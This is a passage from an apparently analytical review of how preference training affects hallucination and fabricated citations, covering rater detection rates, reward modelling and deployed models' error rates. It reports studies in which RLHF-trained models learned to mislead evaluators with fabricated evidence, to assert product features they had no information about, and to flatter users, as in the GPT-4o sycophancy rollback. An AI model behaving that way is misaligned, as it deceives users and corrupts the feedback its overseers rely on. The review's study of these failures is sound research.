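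GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. The open-domain figure comes from nine sets of questions that OpenAI designed to provoke factual errors, with answers judged against ideal ones written by people. GPT-4 also had a much more capable base model than GPT-3.5, so the comparison can't show how much of these large gains came from greater knowledge and how much from training to avoid hallucination.

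TruthfulQA allows a better comparison, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 on it before and after post-training, meaning all the training that follows the base model. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after post-training. OpenAI credits its work on hallucination with raising accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. Scale can't explain a difference between two versions of one model. However, post-training included imitation as well as preference feedback, and OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained the test questions.

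GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF. This fits the view that preference training changes which facts a model uses but teaches it few new ones. One TruthfulQA question it still got wrong asks for the surname of a guitarist and singer called Elvis, the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley instead of Perkins.

### Marking the sentence that is wrong

OpenAI's corrected pairs isolate the error by keeping the rest of the answer roughly the same. Raters can instead mark where the error is. Wu and colleagues collected this kind of feedback in 2023 for questions that need a paragraph-length answer. Using reference passages, raters marked three types of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that were wrong or that the passages did not support; and missing information.

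The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each type. One scored short stretches of text for relevance, another scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. The policy's total reward was a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factuality + w₃ × completeness

The developer can therefore use w₂ to set the penalty for an error directly. In a human evaluation, the resulting model made fewer factual errors than both a model trained only to imitate and a model trained on whole-answer preferences.

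Changing the weights also changed the model's behaviour predictably. A higher weight on relevance produced shorter, less complete answers. Developers can therefore see the trade-off between completeness and factual accuracy, though someone still has to choose the weights.

The experiment used a small model, and the raters had access to the relevant passages. Marking individual sentences is much harder when raters first have to find out what is true, and it would help with an invented reference only if someone looked the reference up.

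### Letting raters check the evidence

Another approach is to make the model supply the evidence, so that the rater has less research to do. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, save passages and write an answer that cites them. Raters compared pairs of answers and judged whether the saved passages supported the claims.

The best version generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. This version used the raters' preferences only to select among finished answers, so its success is evidence that the reward model could identify better answers,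 but not direct evidence that training on those preferences makes a model write them. Search also contributed to these results.

DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had a stricter design. The model had to support each answer with a quotation from a retrieved web page, and the software restricted the quotation to text from that page, which made fabricated quotations impossible regardless of the raters' feedback. Raters then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

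Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual search queries to be both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that call for longer explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80% for the remaining answers.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on λ, the penalty for a bad answer. On 100 search queries, answering all of them gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, while declining a third gives about 60 good and 7 bad. The system loses 20 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above 1.5. On the explanatory questions, where the model is weaker, the same rule loses about 14 good answers to avoid 20 bad ones, so abstaining is worthwhile at a much lower λ, above roughly 0.7.

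A supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Nakano and colleagues worried that rewarding WebGPT for convincing raters would give it an incentive to pick sources the raters find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. Such systems can largely eliminate invented sources, leaving errors that come from misleading or badly chosen ones.

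### Deployed models since 2025

Hallucination rates have mostly fallen in more recent models, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are the conspicuous exception. In their April 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. Its predecessor o1 hallucinated on 16%, and the smaller o4-mini on 48%.

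OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The accuracy figures support this, since o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and o1 47%. If both sets of percentages refer to all the questions, o1 declined to answer about 37 questions in a hundred and o3 only about 8. o3 therefore attempted about 29 more questions per hundred than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. So o3 seems to have known more than o1 and to have been much readier to guess. Its training would have had to reward abstention more to prevent this.

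The later figures are better. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) and Aigazine report OpenAI's results for the GPT-5 series. The Next Web (2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which apparently compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Newer model | Compared with | Measure | Earlier rate | Newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o1 | Hallucination on PersonQA | 16% | 33% |
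| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Incorrect claims | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hallucination rate | 12.2% | 4.2% |

Each row is a comparison within one test, so reading down the columns is misleading. It would make GPT-6 Astra seem to hallucinate five times as often as the much older GPT-5.2. Even the same model's results can vary greatly between tests. OpenAI put GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims at 4.5% when it released the model and at 1.1% when it later compared it with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, when presenting its safety tests, that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable because the graders, data and other details change.

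The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or responses. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is closer to what a user experiences. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures (1.5% against 1.1% of claims, and 8.8% against 7.3% of responses), so progress within the series wasn't steady.

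OpenAI built the prompts in the GPT-5.2 test to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, many of which don't require obscure knowledge. Models do much worse on independent tests of factual recall. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, has 6,000 difficult questions and scores them with a penalty λ of 1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of abstaining, which comes to about 41 wrong answers and 6 abstentions per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, knew far fewer of the answers but gave a wrong answer on only 26% of the questions it failed to get right. These results are a year old, and newer models have surely improved on them, but they still show that a model can know more than another and be worse at abstaining when it doesn't know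 the answer.

### Who gets the credit?

None of these falls measures the effect of preference feedback, because laboratories change many things between releases. A larger model trained on better data has learned more facts, so it guesses less often. A model with web search can look things up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have more chances to detect a mistake. OpenAI says the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra range from the make-up of its pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. That grading need not come from people, and a reward from an automatic check can lower the hallucination rate without any rater seeing the answer.

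These causes also interact, so their effects are hard to separate even in principle. A penalty for guessing is more useful when a model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is correct. Search reduces what is lost by abstaining, because the model can look for an answer first. If a laboratory added search and a stricter penalty together and errors fell by two thirds, there might be no correct way to divide the reduction between them.

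A better estimate would come from comparing two copies of one model that differ only in whether their preference data penalises factual errors, tested without search and at similar answer lengths. Lin and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2 70B came reasonably close, but they also changed the example answers, and their factuality preferences came from an automatic checker. Their gain therefore does not measure how much human raters can reduce hallucination.

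## How often do raters miss false claims and invented references?

Raters can only penalise the errors they notice. The detection rate, d, is the share of false claims they mark as false, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of true claims they mark as false. A rater may miss an error because they don't check the claim, because they lack the knowledge, time or access to check it, or because the writing persuades them. The cause matters because more time would help a rushed rater but would do little for one judging an immunology claim without training in the field.

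Researchers have seldom given raters text with known errors and counted how many they catch, and nobody seems to have published the share of fabricated citations that paid raters catch. The best evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging summaries, checking trivia and reviewing scientific papers.

### What crowdworkers miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran two experiments with crowdworkers recruited through the website Prolific. For the first, they collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall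 score.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article, lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A rater can see a refusal on first reading, but usually has to look up a fact to check it.

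The low weight on factual errors has two possible explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. The raters who gave overall scores may have noticed the errors but not minded them much. Alternatively, the raters who marked errors may have missed many, and a regression on such noisy marks underestimates the effect of errors on overall scores.

Simple inattention doesn't explain the result. Hosking and colleagues tested for it by slipping in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored these lower over 97% of the time. But raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though a true statement remains true under the wrong question. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and let it affect how they judge each separate error. A "factual error" mark may therefore partly reflect the rater's dislike of the answer.

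The second experiment tested whether tone affects what raters notice. Hosking and colleagues had five models write 1,500 new answers, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

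| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Highest detection rate the figures allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Sound assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers'. It is an upper limit on the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, because it assumes that every error they reported was real. Crowdworkers reported about three times as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. The researchers found only half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language made little difference to what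 the crowdworkers reported.

These ceilings are rough. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 answers per style, so 24.6% is probably 14 answers out of 57. The differences between styles in that column could easily be chance, but the gap between the columns is too large to be. The crowdworkers' figures are majority verdicts from several raters. If four raters each independently caught 30% of errors, and a tie counted as half, the majority verdict would catch about 22%, so a single rater may do somewhat better than the table shows.

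Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to know which causes which. The rating form labelled this scale "persuasiveness", and a good answer is usually persuasive, so some correlation would exist even if raters had no bias towards a confident tone.

The study has other limits. The models date from 2023 and had between 6 and 52 billion parameters. The raters were crowdworkers without special training, and the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. None of the tasks asked for references. Newer models make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to spot, so the detection rate could now be higher or lower.

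### Raters who don't look

Judging by their pay, raters in that study seem to have had little time to check facts. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for marking the errors in a pair of answers, and median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour. If marking errors paid about as well as the other tasks, a rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt (sometimes a whole news article) and both answers, consider up to ten kinds of error in each, and look up any doubtful facts. Raters who earn a fixed sum per item can raise their hourly pay by not looking facts up.

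Low pay can't be the only reason, because scientists who review papers also leave most references unchecked, even though they usually know the field and have some professional interest in getting it right. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Of all respondents, 91.5% thought authors were mainly responsible for citation accuracy.

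Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, found similar attitudes in interviews with 12 reviewers. Several regarded checking references as the author's job, and one said that if a paper was novel enough, flaws in its account of earlier work wouldn't matter. In a follow-up survey of 203 reviewers, 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking whether citations support a paper's claims. Fewer than 5% of those invited completed the survey, and reviewers interested in citations may have been more likely to reply, so reviewers in general may check even less.

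Recent audits of conference papers found many invalid references that reviewers had let through. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses the results, reports 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers. Each paper had gone through three to five reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched papers from three leading language-technology conferences for references to non-existent works. They found them in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or 2.6% of that year's total. The GhostCite audit of AI and computer-security conferences found invalid citations in 1.61% of 2025 papers, though these include garbled titles of real works, one of which appears in 16 papers.

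A mildly suspicious reader might have questioned some of the fake references without any expertise. Sakai and colleagues show a main-conference paper with a reference to "Y. Zhang and Others" and a preprint number ending in 12345.

Most fakes are harder to find because each paper has only a few among many real references. Papers in the audit by Sakai and colleagues averaged about 42 references, and two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two that the initial screening flagged as suspicious. If one of 42 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12% chance of checking it. With four reviewers working independently, the chance that at least one checks it is about 40%. In practice they would probably do worse, since reviewers tend to look up the same few important references. In the survey by Fang and colleagues, reviewers paid more attention to citations for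 a paper's methods than to those for its background.

These audits can't give a detection rate. They cover only published papers, so they leave out fake references that led a reviewer to reject the paper or that an author deleted before publication. Some reviewers may also have noticed a fake and done nothing. In the GhostCite survey, 44.4% of respondents said they would either check a suspicious reference privately or ignore it.

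### Raters who can't tell

Of the reviewers Fang and colleagues surveyed, 63.1% had trouble finding the exact passage that was supposed to support the claim, 43.3% said that unfamiliarity with the field made citations hard to check, and 40.4% said they sometimes couldn't get access to the cited paper. One interviewee thought that someone without deep knowledge of a field would be unable to verify 90% of its citations.

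These obstacles mostly affect misattributed citations. A rater can usually expose a fabricated citation just by searching for its title, but to expose a misattributed one they need to obtain the paper, find the relevant passage and understand it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* notes that fabricated citations often combine the names of real researchers with invented titles, so raters who rely on prior knowledge may recognise the names and feel reassured.

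Expertise seems to change what raters pay attention to. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from the crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. The crowdworkers more often gave conciseness or specific detail as the deciding factor. Favouring specific detail is a problem when judging citations, because invented references are full of it.

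The comparison exaggerates the difference in skill. The two groups judged different questions, and the specialists had to write a paragraph each time, while the crowdworkers' comments were optional and about a third as long. A rater who mentions accuracy may also judge it wrongly, and Xu, Song and colleagues did not count how many errors either group missed. The specialists often disagreed with each other too, though the researchers attribute this to differing views on which qualities matter most.

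Expert judgement is also slow. The specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question and were paid $3.25 per question, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. At that pace, one specialist working eight hours a day would need about four to eight years of working days to judge 33,000 questions, roughly the number of training prompts that OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT.

A rater who can't tell which answer is right usually still has to choose one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no real opinion. When pollsters add an "I don't know" option, the pattern of answers changes dramatically. The paper's data concern judgements of values and harm, and it grants that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But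 most people would not see a clear difference between two fluent answers about an unfamiliar drug, even if one was wrong. Raters, like models, may therefore need a way to abstain so that they don't have to guess.

### Convincing explanations and long lists of sources

When raters can't check a claim, they have to rely on how the answer reads. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of a convincing explanation. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive, half true and half false. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, or both. The table gives the share of correct judgements, and its last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

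| What participants saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations helped as much as the passages and took about a minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, participants agreed with it about two thirds of the time and did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have sensed a problem. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

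Raters in preference training are in a similar position, because the answer they judge often comes with its own explanation. However, they usually see a second answer too, and a disagreement between the two may prompt them to look something up. The ChatGPT model in this study is also old, and gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims. A newer model would be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations might well be more convincing.

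*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment with 308 people, in which explanations also made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. The finding about sources is encouraging, but the benefit depends on how people use them.

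Votes on Search Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer, suggest that many people don't check answers against their sources. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed over 12,000 votes and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The estimated effect on the vote was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with either effect, a one-unit advantage on the study's scale shifts an even contest to about 57 to 43. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

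Miroyan and colleagues stress that these figures are correlations. A chatbot that cites more pages may also have searched more thoroughly and written a better answer. The users were volunteers who voted on answers to their own questions and had no instructions to check anything. The irrelevant citations pointed to web pages that the chatbots had retrieved, so the study provides evidence about misattributed citations but little evidence about fabricated ones.

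Studies of scientific questions disagree about whether people simply favour more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that answers with more citations consistently received higher scores, even when the text barely discussed the references. On *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, the number of citations mattered less than on Search Arena, and users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred a wider variety of citations but fewer in total, both in votes from SciArena and in votes on another set of research questions.

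That last paper also found, for the second set of questions, that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. A rater can notice such a mismatch from the answer alone, but this check would miss an invented reference that appears in both the text and the list.

### Raters who do better

Selecting raters carefully can make a large difference. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested how well people spot errors in summaries of stories. Participants judged highlighted clauses and could consult the original story. The researchers had altered half of the clauses, for example by swapping one character's name for another's. Workers with good approval ratings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 62% of the clauses correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience,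 paid about $15 an hour, got 90% right.

Accuracy on such a test is not quite the detection rate. With equal numbers of true and false clauses,

accuracy = (d + 1 − f) / 2

so 62% could mean that the Mechanical Turk workers caught 62% of the errors and wrongly flagged 38% of the true clauses. It could also mean that they trusted the text by default, flagged only 10% of the true clauses, and caught just 34% of the errors. For the freelancers, a false-alarm rate of 10% would imply a detection rate of 90%.

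The experiment can't separate the effects of hourly pay, experience and selection, because the freelancers differed from the other workers in all three. It also made checking unusually easy. The evidence was in a single document, the interface highlighted the clause to check, and half of the clauses were wrong, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Finding one false sentence in a long and mostly correct answer is harder.

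Raters' scores also depend on their instructions. Hosking and colleagues required some raters to mark specific errors before giving an overall score, and these raters' scores reflected the errors more closely than those of raters who gave only an overall score. This is an easy improvement for developers who collect preferences, though it can't help with errors that raters fail to find. Developers could also require raters to search for every reference. The computer scientists who checked GPT-4's titles by hand almost never disagreed with the automatic search, so people can judge very reliably whether a work exists if they look it up, though checking what it says takes much longer.

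Even just checking thoroughly that a cited paper exists takes a lot of work. In GhostCite, 16 people took about a month to verify 2,530 suspicious citations, with two people checking each one. These were the difficult cases that software had failed to match to a real paper, so an ordinary reference would take much less time.

### Detection rates by type of claim

For the tests with equal numbers of true and false claims, the rates in this table are based on the assumption that people recognised both equally well. If people tended to believe what they read, they detected a smaller share of the false claims than the table shows.

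| Type of claim | Who judged it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error in a model's answer, ordinary tone | Crowdworkers who could search the web | At most about 21% |
| Factual error in a model's answer, assertive tone | Crowdworkers who could search the web | At most about 9% |
| Deceptive claim, no evidence supplied | Crowdworkers | About 59% |
| Deceptive claim, with Wikipedia passages | Crowdworkers | About 73% |
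| Error planted in a summary, with the original text | Mechanical Turk workers | About 62% |
| Error planted in a summary, with the original text | Freelancers on hourly pay | About 90% |
| Factual error in a long specialist answer | Specialists in the field | Not measured |
| Fabricated citation, when the task is to look it up | Computer scientists | About 99% (agreement with a web search) |
| Fabricated citation in a submitted paper | Expert reviewers | Not measured |
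| Fabricated citation in a model's answer | Paid raters comparing answers | Not measured |
| Misattributed citation in a model's answer | Paid raters comparing answers | Not measured |

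## What does a missed error teach the model?

When a rater doesn't notice that a reference is invented, their choice of answer still enters the training data like any other. If such raters choose more or less at random, the penalty for fabrication gets weaker. But if the invented reference makes an answer more attractive to them, training can reward the model for fabricating.

### Random and systematic misses

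In the earlier example about naps and memory, answer A cites an invented paper, and in answer B the model says it can't recall one. Suppose 30% of raters search for the paper, find nothing and choose B, while the other 70% miss the error and choose A because it is fuller. The reward gap is then ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of B by (0.3/0.7)², or about 0.18, and B falls from 20% of answers to about 4%. The model therefore learns to invent references more often, even though nearly a third of the raters penalised the fake.

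If the 70% choose at random instead, half of them pick B, which brings its total to 65%. The gap is now 0.62, and B rises from 20% of answers to about 46%. Raters caught the fake equally often in both cases, but systematic error reverses the lesson that random error only weakens.

The reversal needs a fairly strong bias towards A. At this detection rate, A wins a majority only if more than 71% of the raters who miss the fake prefer it. Once half of all raters catch the fake, A cannot win a majority, however biased the rest are. On Search Arena, a public voting site, having more irrelevant citations than the other response shifted an even contest to only about 57 to 43. If the raters who missed the fake leaned towards A by that much, B would still rise to about 36%. But B also disappoints a user who asked for a paper, which probably pulls raters towards A more strongly than an extra citation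 would.

### How missed errors lower the bar for answering

Missed errors also change how sure a model should be before it answers. With a perfect rater the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), or 0.75 when an error costs 3 points. Now let the rater catch only a share d of false claims, and let a missed error earn the same single point as a correct answer. A claim with a chance p of being true then earns on average

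1 − (1 − p) × d × (1 + λ)

because it earns 1 point unless it is false and the rater catches it, in which case the model loses that point and λ more. This beats the zero for abstaining when

p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + λ))

If d is 1/(1 + λ) or lower, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so guessing is always the better choice. The table gives the threshold for several penalties.

| Share of false claims that the rater catches | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
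|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 50% | None | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20% | None | None | 0.50 |

With λ = 3, if raters catch 90% of errors of some kind, a model should make a claim of that kind only when it is at least 72% sure. If they catch only 20%, it should guess however unsure it is. A model that can tell these kinds of claim apart will learn to guess only where raters usually miss errors.

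Real penalties may be well below 3. With the λ of about 0.47 from the earlier example, raters would have to catch more than 68% of inventions before abstaining could ever have a higher expected reward than answering.

Raters also mark some true claims as false, at a rate f. Answering pays as long as the chance of a "false" verdict is below 1/(1 + λ). That chance is pf + (1 − p)d, so if d is larger than f the threshold becomes

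p > (d − 1/(1 + λ)) / (d − f)

If raters catch half of all false claims and wrongly flag 10% of true ones, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.63 when the penalty λ is 3. The threshold reaches 1 at λ = 9, and at any higher penalty the model scores best by abstaining, even on facts it is certain of.

A larger penalty therefore can't fully make up for poor detection. Even without false alarms, λ would have to be 17 to raise the threshold to 0.72 for claims whose errors raters catch 20% of the time. That would raise the threshold for the well-checked claims to 0.94, and a false-alarm rate of 6% would then make every answer lose reward on average.

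This model is illustrative, and most of its assumptions don't hold in real training. It scores each claim separately, gives every abstention zero, and assumes that the language model's confidence matches its chance of being right and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that a rater's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on how confident the language model was in it. In practice, the fabrications in which a language model is most confident are probably also the hardest for raters to spot, so they may be penalised least.

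### Training for approval

The calculations so far treat the detection rate as fixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training itself can lower it. The researchers used RLHF on one small model that answered questions about long passages and on another that wrote programs, and paid people to judge the output from before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

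| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

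The answers were barely more accurate than before. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%. With λ at 2, that drop would lower the threshold for answering from 0.44 to 0.05. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and used the full three minutes both times, so they don't seem to have made less effort.

The models invented evidence before and after training, but evaluators found the evidence invented after training more convincing. One question asked how redirecting funds to open-access journals would affect publishing. The trained model supported the wrong option with quoted economic figures that Wen and colleagues classed as fabricated, and one evaluator agreed with the answer because of these statistics.

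For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on an oracle reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct. The models' answers became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the models had not been trained to write persuasive explanations.

However, the experiment has serious faults. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding better.

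Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the original result may also depend on which model Wen and colleagues used. They repeated only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. The programming task had a milder form of the truncation, with about 30% of its problem descriptions cut short.

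The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF when the model and the reward model both have the information they need. They may be better evidence about invented references, because the reward model again sees only the text, and a model that never learned the literature on naps can't supply a real paper. But the models had to pick one of two options and got no credit for abstaining, so we can't tell from the experiment how often they would have guessed if they could have declined.

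Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did allow the model to answer that it lacked information. Their models were assistants in a simulated shop, where users could see only prices and asked about product features. The researchers either told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. They compared Llama-3-8B, a small open model, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

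When the original model had no information about the feature, its responses acknowledged this 62.3% of the time and claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time. After RLHF, these figures were 9.7% and 84.5%. Even when the model had information that the feature was missing, its false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. A user who can see only the price cannot catch such a claim before giving feedback, so this is close to training with a detection rate of zero.

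The model's internal estimates of the truth changed much less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues measured those estimates by giving the model multiple-choice questions and reading the probabilities it assigned to the options. They concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting what it knew, rather than become much more confused about the facts. The test used an artificial shop and a reward that few developers would choose on its own, so the size of the effect may not carry over to training with instructed raters.

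Developers do use users' ratings as part of the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. The model had done well in most internal tests and in a trial with users, whose approval did not reveal the problem. The case is limited as evidence about hallucination, because the problem was flattery and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

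### Errors that start in the reward model

Even if raters judge every claim correctly, the reward model can still score claims wrongly, because it may lack the knowledge behind their verdicts. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model facing an unfamiliar claim tends to give it the typical score of the unfamiliar claims in its training data. If those were all true, it gives high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones.

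A reward model can easily learn to overrate unfamiliar claims when it is trained on the answers of a more knowledgeable model. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B, using biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5 and labelled by the automatic fact-checker FActScore. Some of the claims labelled true drew on information that GPT-3.5 had learned and Llama 2 had not, so the reward model could not recognise them. It learned to score unfamiliar claims too highly, much as a model trained to imitate a better-informed writer learns to guess.

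Kang and colleagues trained a second reward model on Llama 2's own answers to the same prompts. Claims unfamiliar to this reward model were also unfamiliar to Llama 2, so most were false. The reward model, which they call conservative, therefore learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They then used each reward model to train a policy.

| Training | Share of true facts in biographies | Share of true facts in plot summaries |
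|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two policies trained with RL stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward model raised the share of facts that were true almost entirely by removing false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the imitation-only model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is correct at least about the puppets.

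In terms of d and f, a conservative reward model raises more false alarms on unfamiliar claims but misses fewer errors. The extra false alarms did very little harm in these tests, perhaps because a model gets few of its unfamiliar claims right anyway. However, FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, and each policy had only one narrow task.

Kang and colleagues also directly tested the reward for abstaining, on trivia and multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. As the questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often when abstaining also lost 3 points (λ = 0), but abstained more often when it scored 0 (λ = 1.5).

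### Pushing too hard on a flawed reward

A reward model that is right about most ordinary answers can still go badly wrong once a policy is trained to maximise its scores. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models. At each stage they could compare the smaller model's score with the "true" score from the large one.

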